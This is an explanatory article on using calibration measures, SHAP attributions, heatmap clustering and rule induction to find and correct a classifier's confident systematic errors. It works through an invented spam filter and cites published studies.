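# Using explanations to find and correct a trained classifier's systematic errors

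## Confident errors, and what an explanation of a prediction contains

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or genuine for an email, or diseased or healthy for a chest X-ray. Developers train it on examples with known labels, then run it on new inputs. Its errors often resemble one another. Explanation methods, most of them from the past decade or so, assign each part of an input a share of the responsibility for the output. Engineers can use them to work out what a group of errors has in common, then add a step that changes the outputs for such inputs. The trained model whose errors are being studied is called the *base classifier*. Its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change.

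An invented spam filter makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It checks three yes-or-no features of a message, counts yes as 1 and no as 0, and computes

log-odds = −1 + 3·(contains "verify") + 2·(has link) − 1·(known sender)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of spam divided by the probability of genuine mail, so zero means the two are equally likely and a positive number means spam is more likely. A model of this form is called a logistic regression. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns log-odds of z into a score between 0 and 1.

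A genuine notice from the recipient's bank asks them to verify a payment, includes a link, and comes from a known address. The log-odds are −1 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 3 and the score is 0.953, so the notice goes to the spam folder. This is a *confident error*, a wrong prediction to which the classifier gives a high score, for example above 0.95.

### What a score means

A network that chooses among many classes produces one raw number, a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive shares that add up to one, and the largest share serves as the confidence. This calculation does not guarantee that a prediction with confidence 0.95 has a 95% chance of being right. A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example that, of 100 predictions with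 confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. The paper measures departures from calibration with the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

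In 2017 the usual fault was overconfidence. A 110-layer image network had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while the confidence of a small five-layer network of a much older design was close to its accuracy. Newer image models tend to be underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in three recent designs, tested on images like those they were trained on. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single constant fitted on held-out data, cut the error to 0.016. But this fix is fragile, and on the most heavily corrupted images it left another model, EVA, worse calibrated than before. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof that logistic regression is inherently overconfident, even with plenty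 of data and few parameters.

Accepting outputs with high confidence scores and having a person review the rest deals with low-confidence errors but lets every high-confidence error through. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, call the low-confidence errors known unknowns and the high-confidence ones unknown unknowns, and describe confidence scores as "typically not informative" for finding the high-confidence errors.

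Better calibration does not solve this, because calibration is a property of averages. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a calibrated cancer-risk classifier that gives a score of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. If everybody in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do, 0.6 is wrong for both halves. The paper calls the resulting loss the grouping loss and shows that it can be present even when calibration is perfect and accuracy is the best possible. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) makes the same point with a calibrated forecast of 50% heads, which may describe a fair coin or lump together two coins with opposite biases.

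The invented filter has this problem. A fraudulent message that fakes a known address and contains "verify" and a link has the same three features as the bank notice. Both score 0.95, so no threshold can separate them. Suppose 1,000 messages have this score, 950 of them are spam, and 40 of the 50 genuine messages are bank notices. The filter is calibrated at this score, but it is wrong about all 40 notices and only 10 of the other 960 messages.

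Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, point out that some errors are to be expected at any score below 100%. To measure how surprising the errors in a sample are, they divide the number of errors by the number expected from the scores. Two errors are expected in forty messages with a score of 0.95, so the invented bank notices have a ratio of 20. The paper's guided search found errors at ratios above one on real image classifiers that had first been recalibrated with temperature scaling. They note that such a ratio does not prove that the classifier is overconfident overall, because a guided search does not draw a random sample. The bank notices, for example, have a ratio of 20 but belong to a larger set of messages whose average score exactly matches its accuracy.

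### Scattered errors and failure modes

The ten other genuine messages in that count, such as a club's membership form and a friend's joke about phishing, may have nothing in common beyond the three features. The 40 bank notices, however, are a *failure mode*, a describable group of inputs on which the classifier errs far more often than elsewhere. In *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*, Patterson, South and colleagues (2026) observe that systematic errors, unlike random ones, share a cause and therefore a fix. They advise developers to keep finding and fixing systematic errors until they can't feasibly fix any more.

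Two recent papers define "far more often than elsewhere" precisely, in different ways. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) holds the true class fixed and compares the error rate on inputs that have some attribute with the rate on inputs that lack it. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires the group's average loss to exceed the whole population's by a set margin, and the group to be as coherent as possible. Without the coherence requirement, the set of all misclassified inputs would qualify, with an error rate of 100% but no description that anyone could act on.

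Failure modes have several causes. Liu and colleagues deliberately built three failure modes into chest X-ray classifiers. In the first, medical devices such as tubes were strongly correlated in the training images with the absence of a collapsed lung. In the second, side views made up only 2% of the training images that showed an enlarged heart. For the third, they flipped 30% of the positive labels on frontal images. Lakkaraju and colleagues use a simpler example of a classifier trained on black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly in training, so the classifier may rely on colour alone and label every white dog a cat with high confidence.

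These errors are worth searching for because one gap in the data produced them all, so they sit close together. Lakkaraju and colleagues state that no method will do better than blind search unless the available features can describe the group. The filter's three features aren't enough to pick out the bank notices, but the sender's domain, which the filter ignores, might be.

### Dividing a prediction among its features

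An *attribution* gives each input feature a number for how much it raised or lowered one output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of whatever is being examined. People blame causes in the same way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For an image, the baseline may be a black picture, while other methods use an average over the data.

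A *SHAP value* is an attribution computed from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the contributors and the model's output as the total. The value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and |F| is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, including the empty set. v(S) is the expected output when only the values of the features in S are known. The second bracket is therefore the change in the expected output when the value of feature i becomes known too.

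The first bracket is a weight. The features can be revealed one at a time in |F|! orders. The features in S can come first in |S|! arrangements, and those after i can follow in (|F| − |S| − 1)! arrangements. The weight is therefore the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S precede i, and φᵢ is the average change that feature i makes over all orders.

For the invented filter, suppose that 20% of messages contain "verify", 40% have a link and 50% come from a known sender, so that the feature means are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. Features not yet revealed stand at their means. For the word "verify" in the bank notice, the sum has four terms:

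| Already revealed | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −0.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1/3 |
| link | 1.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1/6 |
| known sender | −0.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1/6 |
| link and known sender | 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1/3 |

The change is 2.4 every time, because the filter simply adds its terms. For a linear model with independent features the whole formula shrinks to weight × (value − mean):

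- contains "verify": 3 × (1 − 0.2) = +2.4
- has link: 2 × (1 − 0.4) = +1.2
- known sender: −1 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.5

The baseline is the average output, −1 + 3·0.2 + 2·0.4 − 1·0.5 = −0.1. Adding everything up gives −0.1 + 2.4 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 3.0, the log-odds of the notice, and the sigmoid turns 3.0 into the score of 0.95. Lundberg and Lee call this exact addition local accuracy. (Their formula for linear models prints the constant term as the baseline, here −1, and the total would then be 2.1. The terms add up only from the average output, as the derivation in *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020) confirms.)

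The word "verify" accounts for most of the difference between this message's score and an average message's, and the known sender offsets very little of it. Absent features also receive values. For example, a message without a link gets 2 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.8 for the link feature.

The figures so far are in log-odds. On the scale of the score, the order in which features are revealed also matters, because the sigmoid is curved. With the unrevealed features at their means, "verify" raises the score by 0.43 if it is revealed first and by 0.31 if it is revealed last. The Shapley formula averages over the possible orders. Log-odds give cleaner sums, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that they are further removed from the model's final decision than probabilities are.

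The number of sets S doubles with each added feature, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical for an arbitrary model. The short formula gives exact values for linear models, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a fast, exact method for models made of decision trees. For most other models, software estimates the values from samples.

### Other methods, and explanations of whole datasets

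*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of one input, for instance by deleting words, and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation.

Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Sundararajan and colleagues show the weakness of using the gradient alone with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, although the feature produced the whole rise. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) present layer-wise relevance propagation in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations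 for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. This method passes a network's output score backwards layer by layer. *What is relevant in a text document?* explains that the shares in each layer add up to the original score.

Attribution methods that are all considered reasonable can still disagree. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and baselines of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley rule splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either answer is "somewhat subjective".

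An attribution explains one prediction, so it differs from a ranking of features over a dataset, even when both come from the same numbers. *Quantified Sleep* (2021) notes that a linear model's coefficients apply to all observations, whereas SHAP values apply to one, and global rankings come from aggregating them. A common way to aggregate them is to average their absolute values. For the invented filter this gives 0.96 for "verify", 0.96 for the link and 0.5 for the known sender. "Verify" and the link therefore tie for first place over all mail, although in the bank notice "verify" counts twice as much as the link. They tie because links are more common, which makes up for their smaller weight. Someone who looked only at the ranking would have no reason to suspect "verify" in particular. Ribeiro and colleagues warn more generally that features that matter globally may not matter for a given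 input, and vice versa.

### Right answers from the wrong cue

In the early 1900s a horse named Hans drew crowds in Germany by tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. A commission of 13 people examined him in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested him under different conditions. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. The questioner also had to know the answer. Hans was reading small changes in the questioner's posture and expression as his taps reached the right number, and his owner did not know he was giving these signals.

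Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, call classifiers that are right for a similar reason "Clever Hans" predictors, after the horse. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a program that won an image-recognition contest and identified horses by a copyright watermark that happened to be on many of the horse pictures. Organisers and entrants had overlooked the watermark for years.

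The watermark is a *shortcut feature*, meaning that it predicts the label in the collected data but not in the task itself. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces such features to two sources. Some correlations exist in the world, as when water birds mostly appear in front of water. Others come from the way people gathered the data, as with the watermark. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. It relied on the word "Posting", which has no connection with either subject but occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

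Ordinary accuracy tests miss this because the test data usually contain the same shortcut. The classifier starts making errors when the feature no longer goes with the label, but its score doesn't drop, because the cue is still as strong. If the invented filter's training mail contained hardly any bank notices, "verify" would have appeared almost only in spam, and a weight of 3 would have looked justified.

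### Correcting outputs after training

One response is to retrain. For the invented filter, that means fitting new values for −1, 3, 2 and −1, which could change the score of any message, including the many that the filter already handles well. A *correction* is any step added after training that changes the base classifier's outputs, and here it would leave those four numbers unchanged.

Recalibration is the simplest example. Platt scaling, as Guo and colleagues describe it, replaces the score σ(z) with σ(az + b), where σ is the sigmoid and a and b are fitted constants. The network's own parameters stay fixed. This can make scores match observed frequencies more closely on average, but it cannot separate the bank notice from fraudulent messages that also have log-odds of 3, because they all get the same new score.

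Corrections for failure modes therefore need to treat some inputs differently from others. A hand-written rule can do this, and so can an *error detector*, a second model that predicts whether an output of the base classifier is wrong. If it predicts an error, the system can use *referral*, withholding the automatic output and passing the case to a person. A *second-stage classifier* instead replaces the base classifier's label with its own.

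All of this requires labelled examples that were not used in training, because many models fit their training data almost perfectly and make few errors on it. Engineers study the errors and build the correction using a *development set* of such examples. To find out whether the correction works, they need a *fresh test set* of labelled examples that nobody looked at while building it.

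## Finding groups of errors by comparing explanations

An engineer who sets out to correct a classifier starts with a list of wrong predictions and often no idea what they have in common. Attributions can help, because errors with a shared cause should have similar explanations. The search has five steps:

1. Run the base classifier on the development set and pick out the confident errors.
2. Compute attributions for these errors and for the correct predictions.
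3. Put predictions with similar attributions into groups.
4. Compare each group with correct predictions of the same class. If the filter wrongly marked a group of messages as spam, compare them with real spam that it also marked as spam.
5. Describe the group in words, then count how many development inputs fit the description and how many of those are errors.

Without step 4, an engineer can mistake a general pattern in the classifier's behavior for a cause of its errors. For example, every message that the invented spam filter scores above 0.95 has a large attribution for "verify", whether or not the message is spam.

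In step 3, attributions have an advantage over raw inputs because they measure every feature on one scale, its effect on the output, and leave out differences that don't affect the output. For example, two horse photographs may look nothing alike even though the classifier relied on the same corner of both. But attributions can also hide what errors have in common. The invented filter ignores the sender's domain, so the domain's SHAP value is zero for every message. Comparing SHAP values therefore can't show that many of the misclassified messages come from banks, and engineers still have to read the messages to find that out.

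### Clustering attributions

Clustering algorithms sort items by similarity without any labels to guide them. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied one to heatmaps, which are attributions drawn as pictures, and called the procedure spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horse photographs, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
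2. Shrink the heatmaps to one small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this by adding up the values within each cell of a coarser grid.
3. Apply spectral clustering to the small heatmaps.
4. Look for large gaps between successive eigenvalues, which indicate well-separated clusters, and show those clusters to a person.
5. If desired, draw the result as a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.

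Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, spell out the calculation in step 3. The similarity of heatmaps i and j can be

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ is the distance between the two heatmaps, treated as lists of numbers, and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Usually only near neighbours keep their similarity, and all other pairs get zero. The similarities form a table S. D is a table with the row sums of S on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, I is the identity matrix, and the algorithm computes

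L = I − D⁻¹S

An eigenvector of L contains one number per heatmap. When its eigenvalue is small, similar heatmaps have similar numbers. The algorithm takes the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, uses their numbers as new coordinates for the heatmaps, and runs an ordinary clustering method such as k-means on these coordinates.

A made-up example with four heatmaps shows why this works. Heatmaps 1 and 2 have a similarity of 1, as do heatmaps 3 and 4, while every other pair has a similarity of 0.05. The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0.18, 1.91 and 1.91. The large gap after the second eigenvalue indicates two clusters. The heatmaps have coordinates (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, −1) in the first two eigenvectors, so any clustering method can separate the two pairs.

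Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the classifier that relied on a watermark, using the horse photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images. The heatmaps formed four clusters. Those in one cluster highlighted the horse and rider, and those in another highlighted wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two clusters highlighted the watermark, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the watermark.

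The watermark probably produced two clusters because SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, and shrinking pictures of different shapes to one size puts the mark in different places. An engineer may therefore need to merge clusters. The engineer also has to decide whether the hurdles count as a shortcut, since they go with horse riding but aren't horses. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, point out that whether a feature counts as a shortcut often depends on expert knowledge and on what people expect of the model.

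SpRAy's stronger result was finding an error less obvious than the watermarks, in a neural network trained on the same kind of images. The network accepts only square pictures, so the developers had padded the edges of the others. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. They noticed it only after the eigenvalues for the aeroplane class showed large gaps.

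SpRAy groups predictions by how the classifier reached them, whether or not they are correct. On the collected photographs, the watermark mostly led to correct answers, so clustering only the errors could have missed it. It is therefore safer to cluster all predictions of a class and then compute each cluster's error rate.

The method also needs more human work than its first description suggests. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote that it summarised the horse strategies "without any human interaction", but somebody still had to look at each cluster and name it. Anders and colleagues found that it required considerable manual analysis, particularly for datasets the size of ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and over a million images. Earlier applications had mostly used datasets of hundreds of images. Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to automate more of the work.

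Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy can label which images contain a misleading feature under harder conditions. It did well on a simple demonstration with handwritten digits, in which half the zeros were red and all other digits were white. The heatmaps of the zeros split into two clear clusters, one for colour and one for shape. But SpRAy struggled when the misleading feature was complex or the groups were very unequal in size. In one task, the classifier had to recognise blond hair, and the misleading feature was the person's gender. Gender shows in the beard, chin, eyebrows and make-up, so no single spot in the heatmaps represents it.

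Group size was a problem because most of their datasets had only 800 training and 200 validation images, and the rarest group made up 1% of each, or 8 training images and 2 validation images. If the algorithm links each heatmap to its ten nearest neighbours, the heatmaps in a group of two must link mostly to heatmaps outside the group. A rare failure mode can therefore be absorbed into a larger cluster unless the development set has enough examples of it.

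### Comparing the cells of the confusion matrix

Clustering uses the true labels only at the end. Engineers can instead start with the labels by grouping predictions according to a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts predictions by predicted and true class. In a system that detects network attacks, a true positive is an attack that raises an alarm, and a false positive is harmless traffic that raises one. A false negative is an attack that the system misses, and a true negative is harmless traffic that it lets through. Averaging the attributions in each cell gives four profiles, and an analyst can check which profile a new prediction's attributions resemble.

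Mia, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Visually Analyze SHAP Plots to Diagnose Misclassifications in ML-based Intrusion Detection*, built such a procedure for three network-traffic datasets. They used XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and stored the average SHAP values of the 20 most important features in each cell of the confusion matrix. When the classifier raises an alarm, their software draws the alarm's SHAP values as bars over the true-positive averages, and again over the false-positive averages. The analyst judges which overlap is greater. When the classifier outputs "harmless", the analyst compares its SHAP values with the averages for true and false negatives instead. If the plots are inconclusive, the analyst trusts an output with a score of at least 0.9.

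A graduate student in computer science played the analyst and judged 300 cases without knowing the true labels. The student recognised 56 of the 90 errors and wrongly overruled only 3 of the 210 correct predictions. The results look less impressive next to the scores of the errors, which Mia and colleagues report for the whole test data:

| Dataset | Type of error | Share with a score of at least 0.70 | Recognised by the analyst |
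|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | missed attacks | 25% | 12 of 12 |
| CIC-IoT-2023 | false alarms | 37% | 13 of 15 |
| NF-UQ-NIDS-v2 | false alarms | 54% | 11 of 15 |
| NF-UQ-NIDS-v2 | missed attacks | 68% | 9 of 15 |
| CIC-IoT-2023 | missed attacks | 85% | 5 of 15 |
| HIKARI-2021 | false alarms | 92% | 6 of 18 |

The analyst did best where most errors had low scores and worst where most had high ones. One reason to expect this is that SHAP values add up to the difference between the output and the average output. An uncertain alarm therefore has smaller bars, or bars that cancel out, and may resemble the average false alarm for that reason alone. The paper's three worked examples of errors had scores of 0.54, 0.66 and 0.69. A confidence threshold would have sent all three to a person without any plots, and the experiment did not include an analyst who saw only the scores. A fairer test for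 confident errors would compare them with correct predictions that have similar scores.

Errors were also far more common in the experiment than they would be in use. On CIC-IoT-2023 the classifier was right 99.68% of the time, so 10,000 predictions would contain about 32 errors. At the student's success rate on that dataset, an analyst would catch about 19 of them. But the student also overruled one of 70 correct predictions, and at that rate the analyst would wrongly overrule about 140. One case is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but overruling even one in 500 correct predictions would cancel out the gain.

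Averaging over all false positives can also blend several failure modes. Suppose the invented filter wrongly marks two messages from unknown senders as spam. The first contains "verify" but no link, and its SHAP values for "verify", link and known sender are +2.4, −0.8 and +0.5. The second contains a link but not "verify", and its values are −0.6, +1.2 and +0.5. The averages are +0.9, +0.2 and +0.5, which resemble neither message's values. Clustering the explanations within each cell of the confusion matrix avoids this blending.

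Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared the cells for a classifier of harmful comments. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, on 20,000 comments from news sites and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 94%, but a program that flagged nothing would have scored 92%, because that share of the test comments was harmless. The classifier flagged 314 comments, of which 118 were harmless, and missed 120 harmful ones. When choosing examples, the researchers took the classifier's confidence into account to study systematic behaviour rather than borderline cases.

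In false positives, the attributions concentrated on a single word, such as a swear word or a political term. One false positive was a sarcastic remark about a politician looking down on the "deplorable masses". In false negatives, where the harm was indirect or rhetorical, the attributions were weak and spread over many words.

This gives a moderator a plausible idea of what goes wrong, but not a way to tell errors from correct outputs. The paper's summary says the attributions of correctly flagged comments are spread over several words, yet its discussion of SHAP says a few insults dominated those comments too. Weak attributions are also expected for any comment with a low harm score, including harmless ones. Finding what is specific to missed comments would require comparing them with true negatives, which the summary leaves out. Dhara and Sheth give selected examples but don't count how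 often each pattern occurs.

### Learning rules for where errors fall

A third approach treats the search for errors as a classification problem. Engineers give each development input a new label, "right" or "wrong", according to whether the base classifier's prediction was correct. They then train a simple, readable model to predict the new label. Its rules describe where the errors are.

*Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models using Rule Induction* (Cito, Dillig and colleagues, 2021) introduced MMD, a tool of this kind, and tried it on models used by software engineers at Facebook. MMD starts with simple conditions such as "more than two files removed", joins them with "and" to make rules, and joins rules with "or" to make a set. It can't try every combination, so it uses beam search, which keeps only the most promising candidates at each step and extends those. A good candidate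 is short and covers many errors but few correct predictions.

At Facebook, the rules showed that long crash reports from iPhones were a major source of errors in a model called Bug2Commit. Engineers added features to handle these reports, and the errors fell. In another model, which recommended on-call staff, the rules led engineers to an outdated feature that was adding noise to the rankings.

MMD's conditions refer to the inputs rather than to attributions, so a rule can include a feature that the base classifier ignores. In the spam example, a rule could use the sender's domain if the development data included it. However, such a rule shows only where the errors occur, not why, because the base classifier may never have used the features in the rule.

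The search is slow when there are many features. Eberlein, Cito and Grunske (2025), in *Efficient Understanding of Machine Learning Model Mispredictions*, addressed this with a successor, MMDFAST. It first trains a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to predict which outputs are wrong. It keeps the three features that matter most to the forest and discards the rest. It then fits a decision tree at most two questions deep and reads candidate rules off its branches. To choose among them it uses

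F_β = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall)

Precision is the share of covered predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of all errors the rule covers. By default β is 0.5, which favours precision. The tool sets aside the cases the chosen rule covers, fits a new tree to the rest, and stops once the rules cover 60% of the errors. Eberlein and colleagues also considered ranking the features by SHAP values, but a standard importance measure for decision trees gave more consistent results in early experiments.

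One of the 11 datasets concerns merge conflicts, which occur when programmers' changes to the same code clash, and has about 50,000 examples from Python projects. MMDFAST produced the rule that the base classifier tends to be wrong if files changed in parallel and there was more than one commit, or if the change added more than 23 lines. Median precision on test data was 0.34, against 0.17 for MMD, and recall was 0.62 against 0.48. Computing time fell from 32 minutes to under two seconds. MMDFAST balanced precision and recall better than MMD on every dataset except heart failure.

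Even so, most of the predictions that the rules cover are correct. Median precision ranged from 0.20 for hotel bookings to 0.58 for heart failure. How good a precision of 0.20 is depends on how common errors are overall, so *lift*, the error rate inside the group divided by the error rate in the whole dataset, is a more useful measure. Good models are right about 95% of the time on the Python data. If that also holds for this model, a precision of 0.34 is a lift of about 7. The hotel rule covers bookings made between 8 and 228 days ahead, a range so wide that it hardly describes a failure mode.

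For text, engineers must first decide what the conditions can refer to, because individual words are usually too rare. One option is to sum SHAP values by topic. *Accountable Error Characterization* (Misra, Liu and Mahmud, 2021) instead used readable properties of the language, such as questions, thanks, emotional words and mentions of time. The base classifier was trained on film reviews to judge sentiment, and it correctly labelled only 60% of tweets to airlines. For instance, it labelled a complaint about 90 minutes on hold as neutral. A random forest trained on the readable properties then ranked other tweets by how likely the classifier was to be wrong.

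The classifier had misclassified 76% of the 50 tweets at the top of that ranking, compared with 74% of the 50 it was least confident about. It had misclassified half of all the tweets in this test, so both methods beat chance, but by similar amounts. The clearer benefit was that the important properties gave developers some idea of why the classifier failed. Misra and colleagues intended to have people label the likely errors for another round of training.

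### Do SHAP values separate errors better than raw features?

Grouping by attributions makes sense only if errors stand out more in the attributions than in the original data. Arslan, Lebichot and colleagues (2022), in *On the Suitability of SHAP Explanations for Refining Classifications*, tested this together with the bank BGL BNP Paribas, where analysts check each alarm by hand and false alarms waste their time. They used four datasets:

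- Adult has 32,561 people and 12 features, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
- Heloc has 10,459 applications for home-equity credit and 23 features, and the task is to predict repayment problems.
- German Credit has 1,000 loan applications and 20 features, and the task is to predict credit risk.
- BGL Fraud has 29,200 of the bank's transactions and 10 features, and the task is to predict fraud.

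On each dataset they trained a gradient boosting classifier, which adds up many small trees as XGBoost does. They clustered only its positive predictions with k-means, once by the raw features and once by the SHAP values, and measured how well the clusters separated true from false positives.

*Homogeneity* is the fraction of the uncertainty about "true or false positive" that disappears once one knows a prediction's cluster. It is 1 if every cluster contains only one kind. *Completeness* is 1 if all predictions of one kind are in the same cluster. The *V-measure* combines them as 2 × homogeneity × completeness / (homogeneity + completeness). *Adjusted mutual information* also measures agreement but subtracts what chance would produce, so random clusters score about 0. (The formulas printed in the paper would make homogeneity and completeness add up to at least 1. The reported values are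 far lower, so they must come from the standard definitions.)

The first number in each cell is for raw features and the second for SHAP values:

| Measure | Adult | Heloc | German Credit | BGL Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | 0.012 → 0.154 | 0.014 → 0.053 | 0.149 → 0.144 | 0.196 → 0.172 |
| Completeness | 0.004 → 0.059 | 0.005 → 0.017 | 0.050 → 0.061 | 0.099 → 0.050 |
| V-measure | 0.006 → 0.086 | 0.007 → 0.026 | 0.075 → 0.085 | 0.132 → 0.077 |
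| Adjusted mutual information | 0.004 → 0.084 | 0.004 → 0.024 | −0.010 → 0.030 | 0.047 → −0.017 |

SHAP values helped considerably on Adult, slightly on Heloc and hardly at all on German Credit. They made the results worse on the bank's own data, where the clusters matched the true division slightly less well than random clusters would.

Even the best results are low, partly because of how the V-measure works. There are only two kinds of prediction, but k-means made five clusters on Adult, which lowers completeness however pure the clusters are. The ratio of completeness to homogeneity implies that perfectly pure clusters of the same sizes would have reached a V-measure of only about 0.55.

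Homogeneity has no such ceiling, and on Adult it was still only 0.154. For example, suppose 1,000 alarms, 250 of them false, are split into two clusters of 500. If one cluster has 40 false alarms and the other has 210, the homogeneity is about 0.15. It would make sense for an analyst to start with the second cluster, but most of its alarms are genuine, so the analyst couldn't safely dismiss the whole cluster.

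The more basic reason is that SHAP values explain the classifier's output, whether or not that output is right. False positives often result from the same features that produce true positives. K-means also doesn't use information about errors, so it may split the data by age or loan size if those dominate the explanations. And some errors are scattered, with no common cause that a cluster could capture.

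Arslan and colleagues also used subgroup discovery, which searches for rules that describe when a chosen kind of case is unusually common. Because this search uses the labels, it should find errors more easily than clustering does. The table shows the rules' mean lift for false positives, again with raw features first. The last column shows the highest lift of any rule.

| Dataset | Top 10 rules | Top 50 rules | All rules | Highest lift |
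|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.43 → 1.45 | 1.39 → 1.61 | 1.66 → 1.50 | 4.98 |
| Heloc | 1.21 → 1.38 | 1.23 → 1.43 | 1.53 → 1.49 | 4.39 |
| German Credit | 4.32 → 11.12 | 5.38 → 30.56 | 5.96 → 17.71 | 42.40 |
| BGL Fraud | 50.50 → 49.56 | 35.85 → 48.00 | 11.98 → 25.52 | 50.50 |

(For the bank's top ten rules with SHAP values, the paper prints a mean of 45.955, but the sum it gives for the same rules implies 49.56.)

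Rules built on SHAP values were usually better. For false positives, their advantage was statistically significant, with p-values of 0.0013 for the summed lift, 0.0125 for the mean and 0.0038 for the maximum. For true positives, the difference in mean lift was not significant (p = 0.29). The tests seem to treat the top 10, 20 and 50 rules as separate evidence although these lists overlap, so the p-values are probably too low.

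The large lifts for German Credit and BGL Fraud also need careful interpretation. A rule that covers only false positives has a lift of 1 divided by their overall share. For BGL Fraud, the highest lift of 50.5 therefore suggests that only about 2% of positive predictions were false, and the raw features had already produced ten perfect rules. The same calculation for German Credit gives 2.4%, or at most about two dozen false positives among 1,000 applications. A perfect rule there might cover only one or two of them, and the paper does not report how many cases each rule covers. On Adult and Heloc, where false positives made up a fifth or more, the top 50 SHAP rules had mean lifts of only 1.61 and 1.43.

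The tests therefore support using SHAP values alongside the raw features, with the true labels guiding the search. They give little reason to expect clustering alone to separate the errors into their own group.

### A group of 30 messages in the invented filter

Suppose another company starts using the invented spam filter from the earlier example. Genuine payment notices are common at this company, and criminals rarely fake known addresses, so the filter is no longer calibrated. The engineers collect a development set of 2,000 messages. The filter misclassifies 100 of them, or 5%, and 40 of these errors have scores above 0.95.

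Only two combinations of features give such a high score. Both include "verify" and a link, and they differ in whether the sender is known. With the same feature means as before, the 40 errors have these SHAP values:

| Sender | "Verify" | Link | Known sender | Log-odds | Score | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| known | +2.4 | +1.2 | −0.5 | 3 | 0.953 | 24 |
| unknown | +2.4 | +1.2 | +0.5 | 4 | 0.982 | 16 |

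The engineers next count all messages with each pattern, including those that the filter classified correctly. The pattern with unknown senders is common, and nearly all messages with it are spam. The filter misclassifies 16 of these messages but classifies many others correctly, and the engineers cannot use the three features to separate the errors from the correct predictions.

The pattern with known senders occurs in only 30 messages, and 24 of them are genuine. The error rate in this group is 80%, compared with 5% in the whole development set, a lift of 16. A score of 0.953 would imply one or two errors in 30 messages.

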